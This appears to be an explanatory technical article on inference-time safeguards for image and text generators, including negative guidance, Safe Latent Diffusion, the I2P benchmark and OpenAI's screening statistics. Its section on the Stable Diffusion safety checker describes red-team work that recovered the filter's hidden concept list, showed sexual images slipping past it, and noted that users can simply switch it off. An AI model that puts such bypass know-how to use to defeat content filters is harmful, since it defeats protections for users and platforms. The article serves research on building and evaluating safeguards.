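# Inference-time refusal in generative models: filtering or steering outputs without retraining

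## How generative models produce outputs, and where a refusal can be inserted

A generative model is a program trained on a large collection of examples to produce new images, text, audio or video. Its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, store what it has learned. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay fixed once the model is in use. Developers usually gather the training data from the open web, so a large model can often produce things its developers never wanted, such as sexual images or close imitations of a living artist's style.

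Inference-time refusal prevents unwanted outputs while a trained model is running (inference), without changing its weights. Weight-modifying methods change the weights through fine-tuning, direct editing or retraining. The choice is roughly between convenience and permanence. Dong, Guo and colleagues, in *Towards Test-Time Refusals via Concept Negation*, list inference-time refusal alongside dataset filtering, unlearning and protective changes to images, and prefer it because it is quick to test and deploy. Retraining is at the other extreme. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion spent 150,000 GPU-hours training version 2.0 on data without explicit images, according to Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. But anyone who has a copy of the weights can switch off a filter that runs beside them. Gandikota and colleagues therefore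 erased concepts from the weights and claimed that users could not get round the change. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) questions whether an erased concept stays erased after further fine-tuning.

The common label "training-free" covers both methods that modify a model's weights and methods that leave them unchanged. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024), for example, points to techniques that rewrite weights by formula, without training.

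### Diffusion sampling

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add a known amount of random noise to an image and have a neural network estimate that noise from the noisy image. They adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error of the estimate, and repeat this across the dataset with noise levels from faint to total. The network's estimate is called the noise prediction and written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, where $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$ and $\theta$ is the weights.

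Generating an image runs the process backwards. In the procedure of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the sampler does the following:

1. Start from an image $x_T$ of pure random noise.
2. Run the network on the current image to get a noise prediction.
3. Subtract a fraction of the predicted noise, rescale the result, and add a little fresh noise.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new image, and stop when $t$ reaches zero.

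The third step, written out, is

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

Here $z$ is the fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ is its size (zero at the last step). The $\alpha_t$ come from a fixed schedule, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is their product up to step $t$. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\alpha_t$ equal to 0.98 at the noisy end, so the first step removes only about 2% of the predicted noise. Later samplers need far fewer steps. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, got competitive images from as few as 25 runs of the network.

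A text-to-image model also feeds the network an encoded prompt $c$, so that the noise prediction becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$. Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the image and converts the result to pixels at the end. For anyone who wants to interfere, the useful property is that the image comes together gradually, and software outside the network can alter every one of the intermediate states. (The formulas below leave out $t$ as an input to save space.)

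### Guidance

Guidance is an extra term, added at each sampling step, that pushes the output towards or away from something. Dhariwal and Nichol took theirs from a classifier, a network that gives the probability $p(c\mid x_t)$ that a noisy image belongs to class $c$. The gradient of that probability is, for every pixel, the direction of change that would raise it fastest. Classifier guidance replaces the noise prediction with

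$$\tilde\epsilon(x_t,c)=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-w\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

The sign is negative because the sampler subtracts the noise prediction, so the image moves towards the class. The number $w$ sets the strength. In effect, the sampler boosts each image in proportion to $p(c\mid x)^w$. With $w=2$, an image the classifier scores at 0.9 gets nine times the boost of one scored at 0.3, compared with three times when $w=1$. The drawback is that the classifier has to work on half-noisy images, so developers must train one specially and cannot use an ordinary one.

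Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. During training they dropped the label at random (10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well), which taught a single network to predict noise both with a label and without one. At sampling time they combined the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon(x_t,c)=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

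This is the labelled prediction plus $w$ times the difference that the label makes, so classifier-free guidance exaggerates the effect of the label or, in later models, the prompt. Ho and Salimans tested it on small pictures from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Raising $w$ from 0.1 to 4 increased the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the outputs are from real images (lower is better), from 1.55 to 26.22. A score for how recognisable the objects are roughly quadrupled. Strong guidance gives clear pictures that look too much alike. It also needs two runs of the network per step instead of the one needed for plain sampling.

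The subtracted term in guidance can also be used for refusal. Negative guidance uses the model's own noise prediction for a named concept to push the sample away from that concept.

### Next-token sampling and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces them one at a time. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out the standard form, in which the probability of a whole text is a product of one-token predictions:

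$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

At each position the network gives every token $l$ in its vocabulary a score $u_l$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_l=e^{u_l/\tau}/\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the first would have a probability of 88% at temperature 1 and 98% at temperature 0.5. The sampler draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

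Samplers rarely draw from the full list of tokens. Holtzman and colleagues found that doing so gives incoherent text, because tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens add up to a sizeable chance of picking a bad one. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities sum to at least a chosen threshold. Both methods improve quality by excluding some tokens without changing the weights, and a safeguard can exclude tokens in the same way to block unwanted content.

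The probabilities are the last stage of a long computation. Activations are the internal numbers a network computes while processing an input, and unlike the weights, they differ from one input to the next. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token position carries a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it. After the last layer, as *Angular Steering* (2025) describes, a final operation converts the stream into the vocabulary scores, so changing the stream at any layer can change the next token. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) showed a simple way to do this. The method records the activations for a prompt such as "love" and for its opposite, "hate", then adds the difference, called a steering vector, to the stream while the model writes. A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the activations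 without changing them.

### Where a safeguard can act

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they act before, during or after text generation. Splitting the middle stage into three gives five points where a refusal can be inserted, and these also apply to image generation.

| Point | What a safeguard can do there | What the user receives |
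|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Reject the request, or add safety instructions to it | A notice, or an answer to the altered prompt |
| Internal computation | Read the activations with a probe, or shift them with a steering vector | A notice, or a different output |
| Each sampling step | Change the noise prediction, or lower the scores of some tokens | A different output |
| Partial output | Check the text or video so far and halt | A fragment, then a notice |
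| Finished output | Score the whole with an output classifier | The full output, or a notice in its place |

No single point for inserting a refusal is best. Pan and colleagues find prompt-level methods the easiest to apply, since they work even on a model that the user can reach only over the internet, but these methods generalise poorly beyond the cases they were designed for. Changing the computation gives finer control but usually requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for commercial systems. A check on the finished output has the most evidence, but it runs only after the provider has used the compute to generate that output.

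Timing matters most for text that users read as it appears. *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026) re-ranks candidate tokens with a toxicity classifier at every step, which can prevent a toxic phrase before the model writes it. A monitor on partial output can stop the rest of a response but cannot take back what the user has seen. With diffusion models, the difficulty is that early intermediate states are mostly noise. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) partly gets around this by combining the current state with its noise prediction to get a rough estimate of the finished image.

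The points also differ in how easy they are to bypass. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that disguised or indirect wording often defeats filters that read only text. It suggests that monitors on activations are in many cases harder to bypass, because they are tied to the computation that produces the answer, and recommends layering the two.

The distinction between blocking and steering applies at all five points. Blocking returns nothing or a notice, while steering returns a different output, such as a clothed figure where the prompt would have given a nude, or a milder sentence. A user whose harmless request is blocked at least knows that something happened, and can rephrase or complain. If the request is steered instead, the picture may only be slightly worse or slightly off the prompt, and the user may never learn why.

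### Measuring a refusal

The natural measure of how much blocking harms ordinary users is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests or outputs that the safeguard blocks. Steering often involves no yes-or-no decision, so researchers look for damage in the generated images instead.

One tool for this is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes two sets of images through a standard recognition network, Inception-V3, and measures the distance between the two resulting distributions, so a lower FID means a closer match. FID depends heavily on the reference set. Ho and colleagues scored the same model at 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against held-out test images. FIDs from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they share a reference set and preferably the code. FID also doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt. The CLIP score does this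 using CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a common space so that matching pairs lie close together. A higher score means the image is more similar to its prompt. If the score falls on harmless prompts, the safeguard has made the images match users' requests less closely.

Defenses are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts (prompts written or tuned to get past a safeguard) that still yield the unwanted output. Comparisons of this rate deserve some suspicion. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how the number of attempts, and the way of combining them, can change the conclusions drawn from the same benchmark. A prompt that works 1% of the time scores 1% on a single try, but 63% if the tester allows a hundred independent tries and counts any success. The choice of prompts also affects the rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement*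 (2026) disputes a reported success rate of over 80% for political prompts on two OpenAI models, in a discussion of supposedly harmful prompts that are not really harmful.

The choice of evaluator can also distort the results. Ho and Salimans worried that classifier guidance might score well on classifier-based measures partly because it works like an attack on classifiers, changing pixels to raise the score. Coroi guards against a similar problem by steering with one toxicity classifier and scoring the finished text with another, though the two may still make the same mistakes.

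The last measure is added compute, which for a diffusion model can be counted in runs of the network. A 50-step image takes 50 runs without guidance and 100 with classifier-free guidance. Choi and colleagues' form of negative guidance takes 150, because each step needs three predictions (for the prompt, for the unwanted concept and for neither). An output classifier runs once per finished image.

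Harmful requests are usually rare, so even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 1 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The service blocks 95 harmful requests and lets 5 through. It also blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than 9% of the roughly 1,095 blocked requests are harmful.

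Catching more of the harmful requests hardly changes this. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% adds only four correct blocks a day. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% spares about 900 harmless users a day, and nearly half of all blocks are then correct. The problem can be invisible in a laboratory test that uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. With 1,000 of each, the original classifier would block 950 harmful prompts and about one harmless prompt.

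## The Stable Diffusion safety checker: a classifier on finished images

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022, along with a small output classifier called the safety checker. The model generates an image as usual, and the checker compares it with a stored list of unwanted concepts. If the match is too close, the user gets a black image instead. According to *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022), the developers added the checker three days before the public release, and the researchers who had received the model earlier that month got it without any filter.

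### How the check works

The checker relies on CLIP, the model used to compute the CLIP score. OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained its two networks together on 400 million captioned images. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for text.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors $v$ and $c$ agree in direction:

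$$\cos(v,c)=\frac{v\cdot c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because CLIP gives matching texts and images similar vectors, Stable Diffusion's developers could build a filter without training one. They chose 17 words and short phrases, ran them through CLIP's text network, and stored the resulting vectors (768 numbers each) with a hand-set threshold for each concept. They did the same for three "special care" concepts, all of which describe children. For every finished image, the checker then does the following:

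1. Turn the image into a vector $v$ with CLIP's image network.
2. Compare $v$ with the three special care vectors. If any similarity passes its threshold, set an adjustment $a$ to 0.01. Otherwise leave it at 0.
3. For each of the 17 concepts, with vector $c_i$ and threshold $t_i$, compute the score $s_i=\cos(v,c_i)-t_i+a$.
4. If any score is above zero, black out the image.

The value of 0.01 comes from a copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Adding it to every score has the same effect as lowering every threshold by 0.01. That is a larger change than it may seem because the 17 thresholds all lie between 0.18 and 0.22.

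Suppose the model draws adults at a swimming pool, then draws the same scene with a child in it. The thresholds below are the checker's actual thresholds for three of its concepts. The similarities are invented and, for simplicity, the same for both pictures.

| Concept | Threshold | Similarity | Score, adults only | Score, with a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sexual | 0.18 | 0.150 | −0.030 | −0.020 |
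| nude | 0.19 | 0.185 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| naked | 0.19 | 0.170 | −0.020 | −0.010 |

The first picture narrowly passes. In the second, the similarity to "young child" is 0.23, above that concept's threshold of 0.22, so the adjustment applies and raises the score for "nude" above zero. The user gets a black picture. The stricter rule makes the checker more careful with images of children, but here it produces a false positive.

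### What it blocked and what it missed

The developers published the 17 concepts as vectors, without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the phrases exactly by testing guesses, and found close matches for the other two. They later learned that an obscure repository belonging to LAION, the organisation that compiled Stable Diffusion's training images, contained a plain list of the phrases, which confirmed their results.

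All 17 concepts were about nudity or sex, so the filter did not block violence or gore. When Rando and colleagues asked for a picture of a person being killed, the filter let the images through. The special care rule only tightens the thresholds for the sexual concepts, so it did not block violent pictures of children. Rando and colleagues also found that users could get sexual images past the filter.

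The filter also blocked pictures that broke no rule. When the team asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blacked out 8 of 15 attempts, though none of the blocked pictures were explicit. It blocked none when the prompt named Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead. This happened because CLIP places images of Trump close to the vector for "nsfw" (not safe for work). The filter also blocked some abstract images, which matched both a special care concept and a nudity concept. CLIP learned its associations from web captions, and a filter built on CLIP inherits them, including unintended ones.

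This informal test had too few attempts to estimate the blocking rate precisely. A result of 8 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 79%. The contrast with the other names is much harder to explain by chance. Rando and colleagues did not measure how often the filter blocks harmless images in general. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which presents a guidance method, leaves the checker out of its experiments, citing a high false-positive rate, but describes it as suitable for warning users.

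### The hidden list

Stable Diffusion's developers told Rando and colleagues that they hid the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's documentation, natolambert gives a different reason, which is that hiding them makes the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

Rando and colleagues accepted that sparing users explicit content was a valid aim, but thought the drawbacks outweighed it. A company building an app on Stable Diffusion could not tell that the filter ignored violence, so it had no reason to add a stronger one. A secret list could also be used to censor content without anyone noticing. Citing an old principle of computer security, that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its parts, they asked developers to publish the known weaknesses of their filters. The checker's own documentation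 was nearly empty at the time, with most entries in the *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* from CompVis, the research group behind Stable Diffusion, reading "More information needed".

The secrecy did very little to prevent reverse-engineering. Finding the hidden words took about a minute on a graphics processor that anyone can rent for less than a dollar. The secrecy mostly kept the words from developers who wanted to use the filter properly and had no reason to search for them.

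### The cost of waiting for the finished image

The check takes little compute, with one run of CLIP's image network and 20 comparisons between short vectors. Generating the image takes much more, since 50 guided steps require 100 runs of the diffusion model, and a blocked user who tries again has to repeat them all. If the filter's true block rate for the Trump pictures were 8 in 15, a user would need just over two attempts on average to see one, or about 214 runs of the diffusion model.

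A more serious weakness is that the filter is optional. The checker is a separate program that runs after the model, and whoever runs the code decides whether to use it. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documentation lists it as one component among several and allows for images generated without a safety check. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a forum thread about a later version of the model, users were trying to get the checker to work. In another thread, *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a user complained that the checker had wrongly flagged a picture of a toy flying a plane, and said he had then disabled it.

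A better classifier would be just as easy to leave out. The safety checker can help a website owner keep explicit pictures off the site, but it cannot stop someone who has the weights and wants those pictures. Rando and colleagues argued that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably work much better than any output filter, though they did not test this.

### Finished-image screening in hosted services

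When a company runs the model on its own servers, users don't have the weights and cannot remove the filter. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers image generation in ChatGPT, gives the most detailed published figures on how well screening works in that setting. With blocking of prompts and outputs, 4.5% of results were unsafe, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding refusals by the chat model itself cut unsafe results to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%.

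OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a much more elaborate screening system than Stable Diffusion's 17 stored vectors. Classifiers first check the prompt. A "safety reasoning model", which can read both text and images and which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, then checks the image generator's inputs and the finished picture. The policies cover sex, violence and biology. They include biology because an expert on biological weapons judged that a few of the infographics in OpenAI's tests were accurate enough that they might help a novice make something dangerous.

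OpenAI tested this system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images, in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it generates an image. A separate grader used the consensus of ten judgements to identify images that broke the rules.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
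| Share of these caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Images missed by both | 27 | 58 |

Checking the image worked better than checking the prompt, and using both worked better still. In standard mode, the image check alone would have missed 87 forbidden images, and the prompt check caught 60 of those. If the two checks' mistakes were unrelated, about 20 images would have passed both. The actual number was 27, so the checks have only a slight tendency to miss the same images.

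The share of all generated images that were forbidden and undetected was almost the same in the two modes, at 0.8% and 0.9%. The table shows a higher miss rate for thinking mode, where one forbidden image in eight got past both checks. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture, so it drew far fewer forbidden images, but the ones it did draw were harder to catch. A catch rate alone can therefore mislead, because it depends on which images the model generates.

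By September 2026 OpenAI had two newer image models, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* breaks down the results by subject. Users would have seen an unsafe image for 1.09% of adversarial prompts with one model and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for the older Images 2.0 on the same prompts. These differences were not statistically significant. Images 2.0 had earlier scored about 0.9%, but on a different test, so figures from separate system cards are a poor guide to progress.

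With the better of the two new models, OpenAI's safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and let an unsafe image through for 0.52%. For prompts about crime and other wrongdoing, they blocked only 10.2% and let an unsafe image through for 2.86%. If every block was correct, the safeguards stopped over 99% of unsafe results in the sexual category but only about 78% in the wrongdoing category. One likely reason is that nudity is easy to see in a picture, while an image that helps someone commit a crime may look ordinary.

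Neither of these 2026 system cards gives a false-positive rate, which is a large gap at OpenAI's scale. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with its products. If the safeguards wrongly blocked one in a thousand, they would block 4 million harmless images a week. OpenAI also measured the catch rates with its own prompts and grader, and a forbidden image that the grader fails to flag is not counted as a miss. Outside testers have continued to find failures. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes an investigation, reported by the BBC, in which ChatGPT produced graphic violence and sexualised images despite its safeguards.

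OpenAI has published more about the errors for one category, child sexual abuse material. In November 2026 it released a free image classifier for this material to vetted organisations. The classifier can also indicate whether an image may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would find about as many abusive images as its existing tool while flagging 48% fewer images overall. By that estimate, each flag would be nearly twice as likely to be correct. At fal, a company that hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags.

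The classifier caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues still praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, because other developers of such classifiers have released nothing that would show whether theirs do better.

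## Subtracting an unwanted concept during sampling: Safe Latent Diffusion and ProtoRe

Unlike the safety checker, negative guidance acts during sampling and needs no separate classifier. It uses the model's own noise prediction for the unwanted concept to determine which direction to avoid.

### Negative prompting

Let $c$ be the user's prompt and $\tilde c$ the unwanted concept, written as text (for example "nudity"). The difference $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ is the change that naming the concept makes to the noise prediction. The simplest form of negative guidance subtracts a fixed multiple $k$ of that difference at every step:

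$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)]-k\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)]$$

Without the last term, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance, where $s$ equals the earlier formula's $1+w$. A common value of $s$ is 7.5.

Many image tools let users type a "negative prompt". The usual implementation keeps the formula for classifier-free guidance but uses the prediction for the unwanted concept in place of the prediction without a prompt. This is equivalent to the formula above with $k=s-1$, so at a scale of 7.5 the sampler subtracts 6.5 times the difference. The prediction without a prompt cancels out, so each step needs only two runs of the network, the same as ordinary guidance. Choosing $k$ independently of $s$ requires a third run, for the prediction without a prompt.

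The fixed multiple is imprecise because it applies to the whole image whether or not the unwanted concept was going to appear. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) found that a negative prompt can strengthen the noise prediction for the wanted prompt in some directions, and proposed applying it only in the middle of sampling. Some newer models generate an image in a single step, and *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024) reports that classifier-free guidance fills their outputs with artefacts, so ordinary negative prompting does not work on them directly.

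### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues designed *Safe Latent Diffusion* in 2022 to make the subtraction selective. Their unwanted concept is a single text of 20 terms, from "hate" to "cruelty". Anyone can read or edit it, unlike the hidden list in Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The method replaces the fixed subtraction with a safety term $\gamma_t$:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)-\gamma_t]$$

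$$\gamma_t=\mu\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)]+s_m\nu_t$$

The weight $\mu$ is different for every number in the compressed image. It depends on the gap $d=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c)$ between the prediction for the prompt and the prediction for the concept:

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min(1,\;s_S\,|d|) & \text{if } d<\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

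The threshold $\lambda$ decides which numbers the method corrects, and the safety scale $s_S$ decides how quickly the correction reaches full strength. (The published formula has "max" in place of "min", but the accompanying text describes a weight clipped at 1.)

Three invented examples show how this differs from negative prompting. Each row follows one number in the compressed image and uses $s=7.5$, $\lambda=0.01$, $s_S=1000$ and no momentum.

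| No prompt | User's prompt | Unwanted concept | Result with ordinary guidance | With Safe Latent Diffusion | With negative prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.1200 | 0.1204 | 0.250 | 0.189 | 0.117 |
| 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.345 |
| 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.130 | 0.025 | −0.200 | −0.170 |

In the first row, the prompt and the concept lead to almost the same prediction, and Safe Latent Diffusion makes a moderate correction with a weight of 0.4. In the second row, the prompt's prediction is above the concept's by more than the threshold, so the method doesn't change the number, while negative prompting does. The test is rough because it compares the two predictions with each other but not with their starting point. In the third row, the prompt was already moving the number away from the concept, but the method pushes it further.

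The formula also reduces the weight as the predictions for the prompt and the concept get closer, because $d$ shrinks. If a user typed exactly the text of the unwanted concept, the weight would be zero and the method would do nothing.

The method has two further parts. A warm-up period of $\delta$ steps leaves the early image alone, so that its overall composition survives and the correction changes only the details. Momentum, written $\nu_t$, is a running average of past corrections:

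$$\nu_{t+1}=\beta_m\nu_t+(1-\beta_m)\gamma_t$$

Here $t$ counts up from the first sampling step, and $\nu$ starts at zero. Momentum builds up during the warm-up, before the sampler applies the correction. It strengthens the correction wherever the push keeps the same direction, which helps with unwanted content that fills much of the picture. With $s_m=0.5$, momentum eventually doubles a constant push.

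Schramowski and colleagues recommended four settings, on the grounds that an adult artist and a four-year-old need different limits.

| Setting | Warm-up steps $\delta$ | Safety scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum scale $s_m$ | Momentum decay $\beta_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
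| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The Weak setting usually removes superficial splashes of blood but not severe injuries, and it may leave nudity in an oil painting. Where the undefended model would draw a nude, the Medium setting tends to add something like a bikini, and the two stronger settings add progressively more clothing, up to a dress.

The Max setting loses most of the selectivity. Nearly every number passes its threshold of 1.0, and its safety scale of 5,000 gives full weight to any gap above 0.0002. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the sampler then subtracts about 7.5 times the difference, and momentum can raise this to 15 times. Negative prompting subtracts 6.5 times the difference. Schramowski and colleagues observed that Max often changes images about as much as negative prompting does.

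### The cost of a third prediction

Safe Latent Diffusion needs all three predictions at every step, including the warm-up steps, so a 50-step image takes 150 runs of the network instead of 100. The Weak setting has no momentum to build up, so an implementation could skip the third prediction during that setting's 15 warm-up steps and run the network only 135 times.

The measured slowdown is close to what this count suggests. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, timed batches of four images at 15.8 seconds with ordinary guidance and 22.7 seconds with Safe Latent Diffusion, an increase of 44%. Memory use rose from 8.2 to 13.5 gigabytes. This overhead is large for a company that serves millions of images, since it applies to harmless requests too.

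The relative slowdown from subtracting a concept can be larger on newer models. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that FLUX-dev takes 25.6 seconds per image on its own and about twice as long, 50.4 seconds, with a negative prompt applied through classifier-free guidance.

### The I2P benchmark

To test their method, Schramowski and colleagues built Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts. They chose 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they took up to 250 prompts from Lexica, a site that collects Stable Diffusion images and the prompts behind them. Lexica finds images by their CLIP similarity to the search term, so it could return a prompt whose image looked relevant even if its wording did not. An automatic text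 classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, and a filter for offensive words would miss most of them.

The team generated ten images per prompt and ran two classifiers on each: NudeNet, which detects exposed genitalia, and Q16, which detects a wider range of offensive content. An image counted as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. The table also gives the FID on 30,000 captions from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs.

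| Method, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Inappropriate images on I2P | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 39% | 14.43 |
| Negative prompting | 18% | not given |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 9% | 18.76 |

Schramowski and colleagues say that their method suppresses more than negative prompting, but this is true only of the Strong and Max settings. Negative prompting beat Weak easily and Medium by a point, with two-thirds of the compute. A better argument for the extra compute is that a provider can choose how much to alter images, and users keep the negative prompt for their own purposes.

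The 9% figure is probably close to the lowest score this test can give. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers wrongly flag harmless images at about the same rate, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish a method that leaves a few bad images from one that leaves none. The test also favoured the method, because 14 of the 20 terms in the method's unwanted concept were also keywords for collecting the prompts. I2P is therefore a better test of how well the method removes content its designers specified than of how well it removes content they did not think of.

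Inappropriate images are also spread unevenly across prompts, which the averages hide. Across 25 prompts, the worst batch of images was on average 96% inappropriate without a safeguard, 72% with Strong and 60% with Max. Some of this comes from false alarms, whose effect is exaggerated by looking only at the worst batch, but the guidance clearly worked poorly on a few prompts. On adversarial prompts, Na and colleagues found that Safe Latent Diffusion cut the attack success rate from 92% to 24%. Their method, which adjusts the encoded prompt with the help of a classifier, cut it to 21% and changed the images much less, but needed 45 gigabytes of memory at full numerical precision.

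The evidence on image quality is mixed. FID rose with every increase in strength, and Gandikota and colleagues got worse values when they repeated the measurement, 18.71 for Medium and 25.29 for Max. But human raters found the guided image at least as good as the original in 62% to 64% of judgements. Those percentages include ties, so they would exceed 50% even if raters had no preference. In the detailed results, raters moved from indifference to preferring the guided images as the strength increased. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this shift to more cheerful content, such as happy pets.

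I2P also allows a comparison between steering and training on filtered data. On its sexual prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 35% of the time and version 2.0, trained without explicit images, 29%. With the Max setting, the rates fell to 6% for version 1.4 and 5% for version 2.0. Steering the old model reduced inappropriate images far more than retraining did, although the two versions also have different text encoders. Filtering looks more effective under a broader definition of nudity. Gandikota and colleagues generated one image per prompt, counted those showing any of several exposed body parts, and found 796 from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

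Rando and colleagues recommended removing sensitive images before training, but Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing them entirely, because negative guidance works only if the model has learned what to avoid. Their combined result suggests that the two approaches can coexist, at least when the filtering is incomplete. Version 2.0 still generated sexual images, so it had evidently learned enough of the concept for the guidance to work.

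A second experiment tested whether the model associated some countries with nudity even when the prompt didn't ask for it. Schramowski and colleagues generated 100 images of "[country] body" for each of 50 countries. Over 75% of the images for Japan showed nudity, compared with an average of 35% across countries. The Strong setting reduced these figures to 12% and 9%, respectively, but countries with more nudity before still tended to have more afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.52).

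I2P has stayed in use longer than most image benchmarks. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) still uses it, with Safe Latent Diffusion's Medium, Strong and Max settings as baselines.

### Why subtraction assumes independence

A noise prediction is, up to sign and scale, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image $x$ shows the concept $\tilde c$ is proportional to $p(x\mid\tilde c)/p(x)$. Subtracting the difference between the predictions with and without the concept at each step therefore amounts to dividing the probability of each image by $p(\tilde c\mid x)$, so images that probably show the concept become rarer.

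Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, used this to define a NOT operator for diffusion models:

$$p(x\mid c,\text{ not }\tilde c)\;\propto\;p(x)\,\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(\tilde c\mid x)}$$

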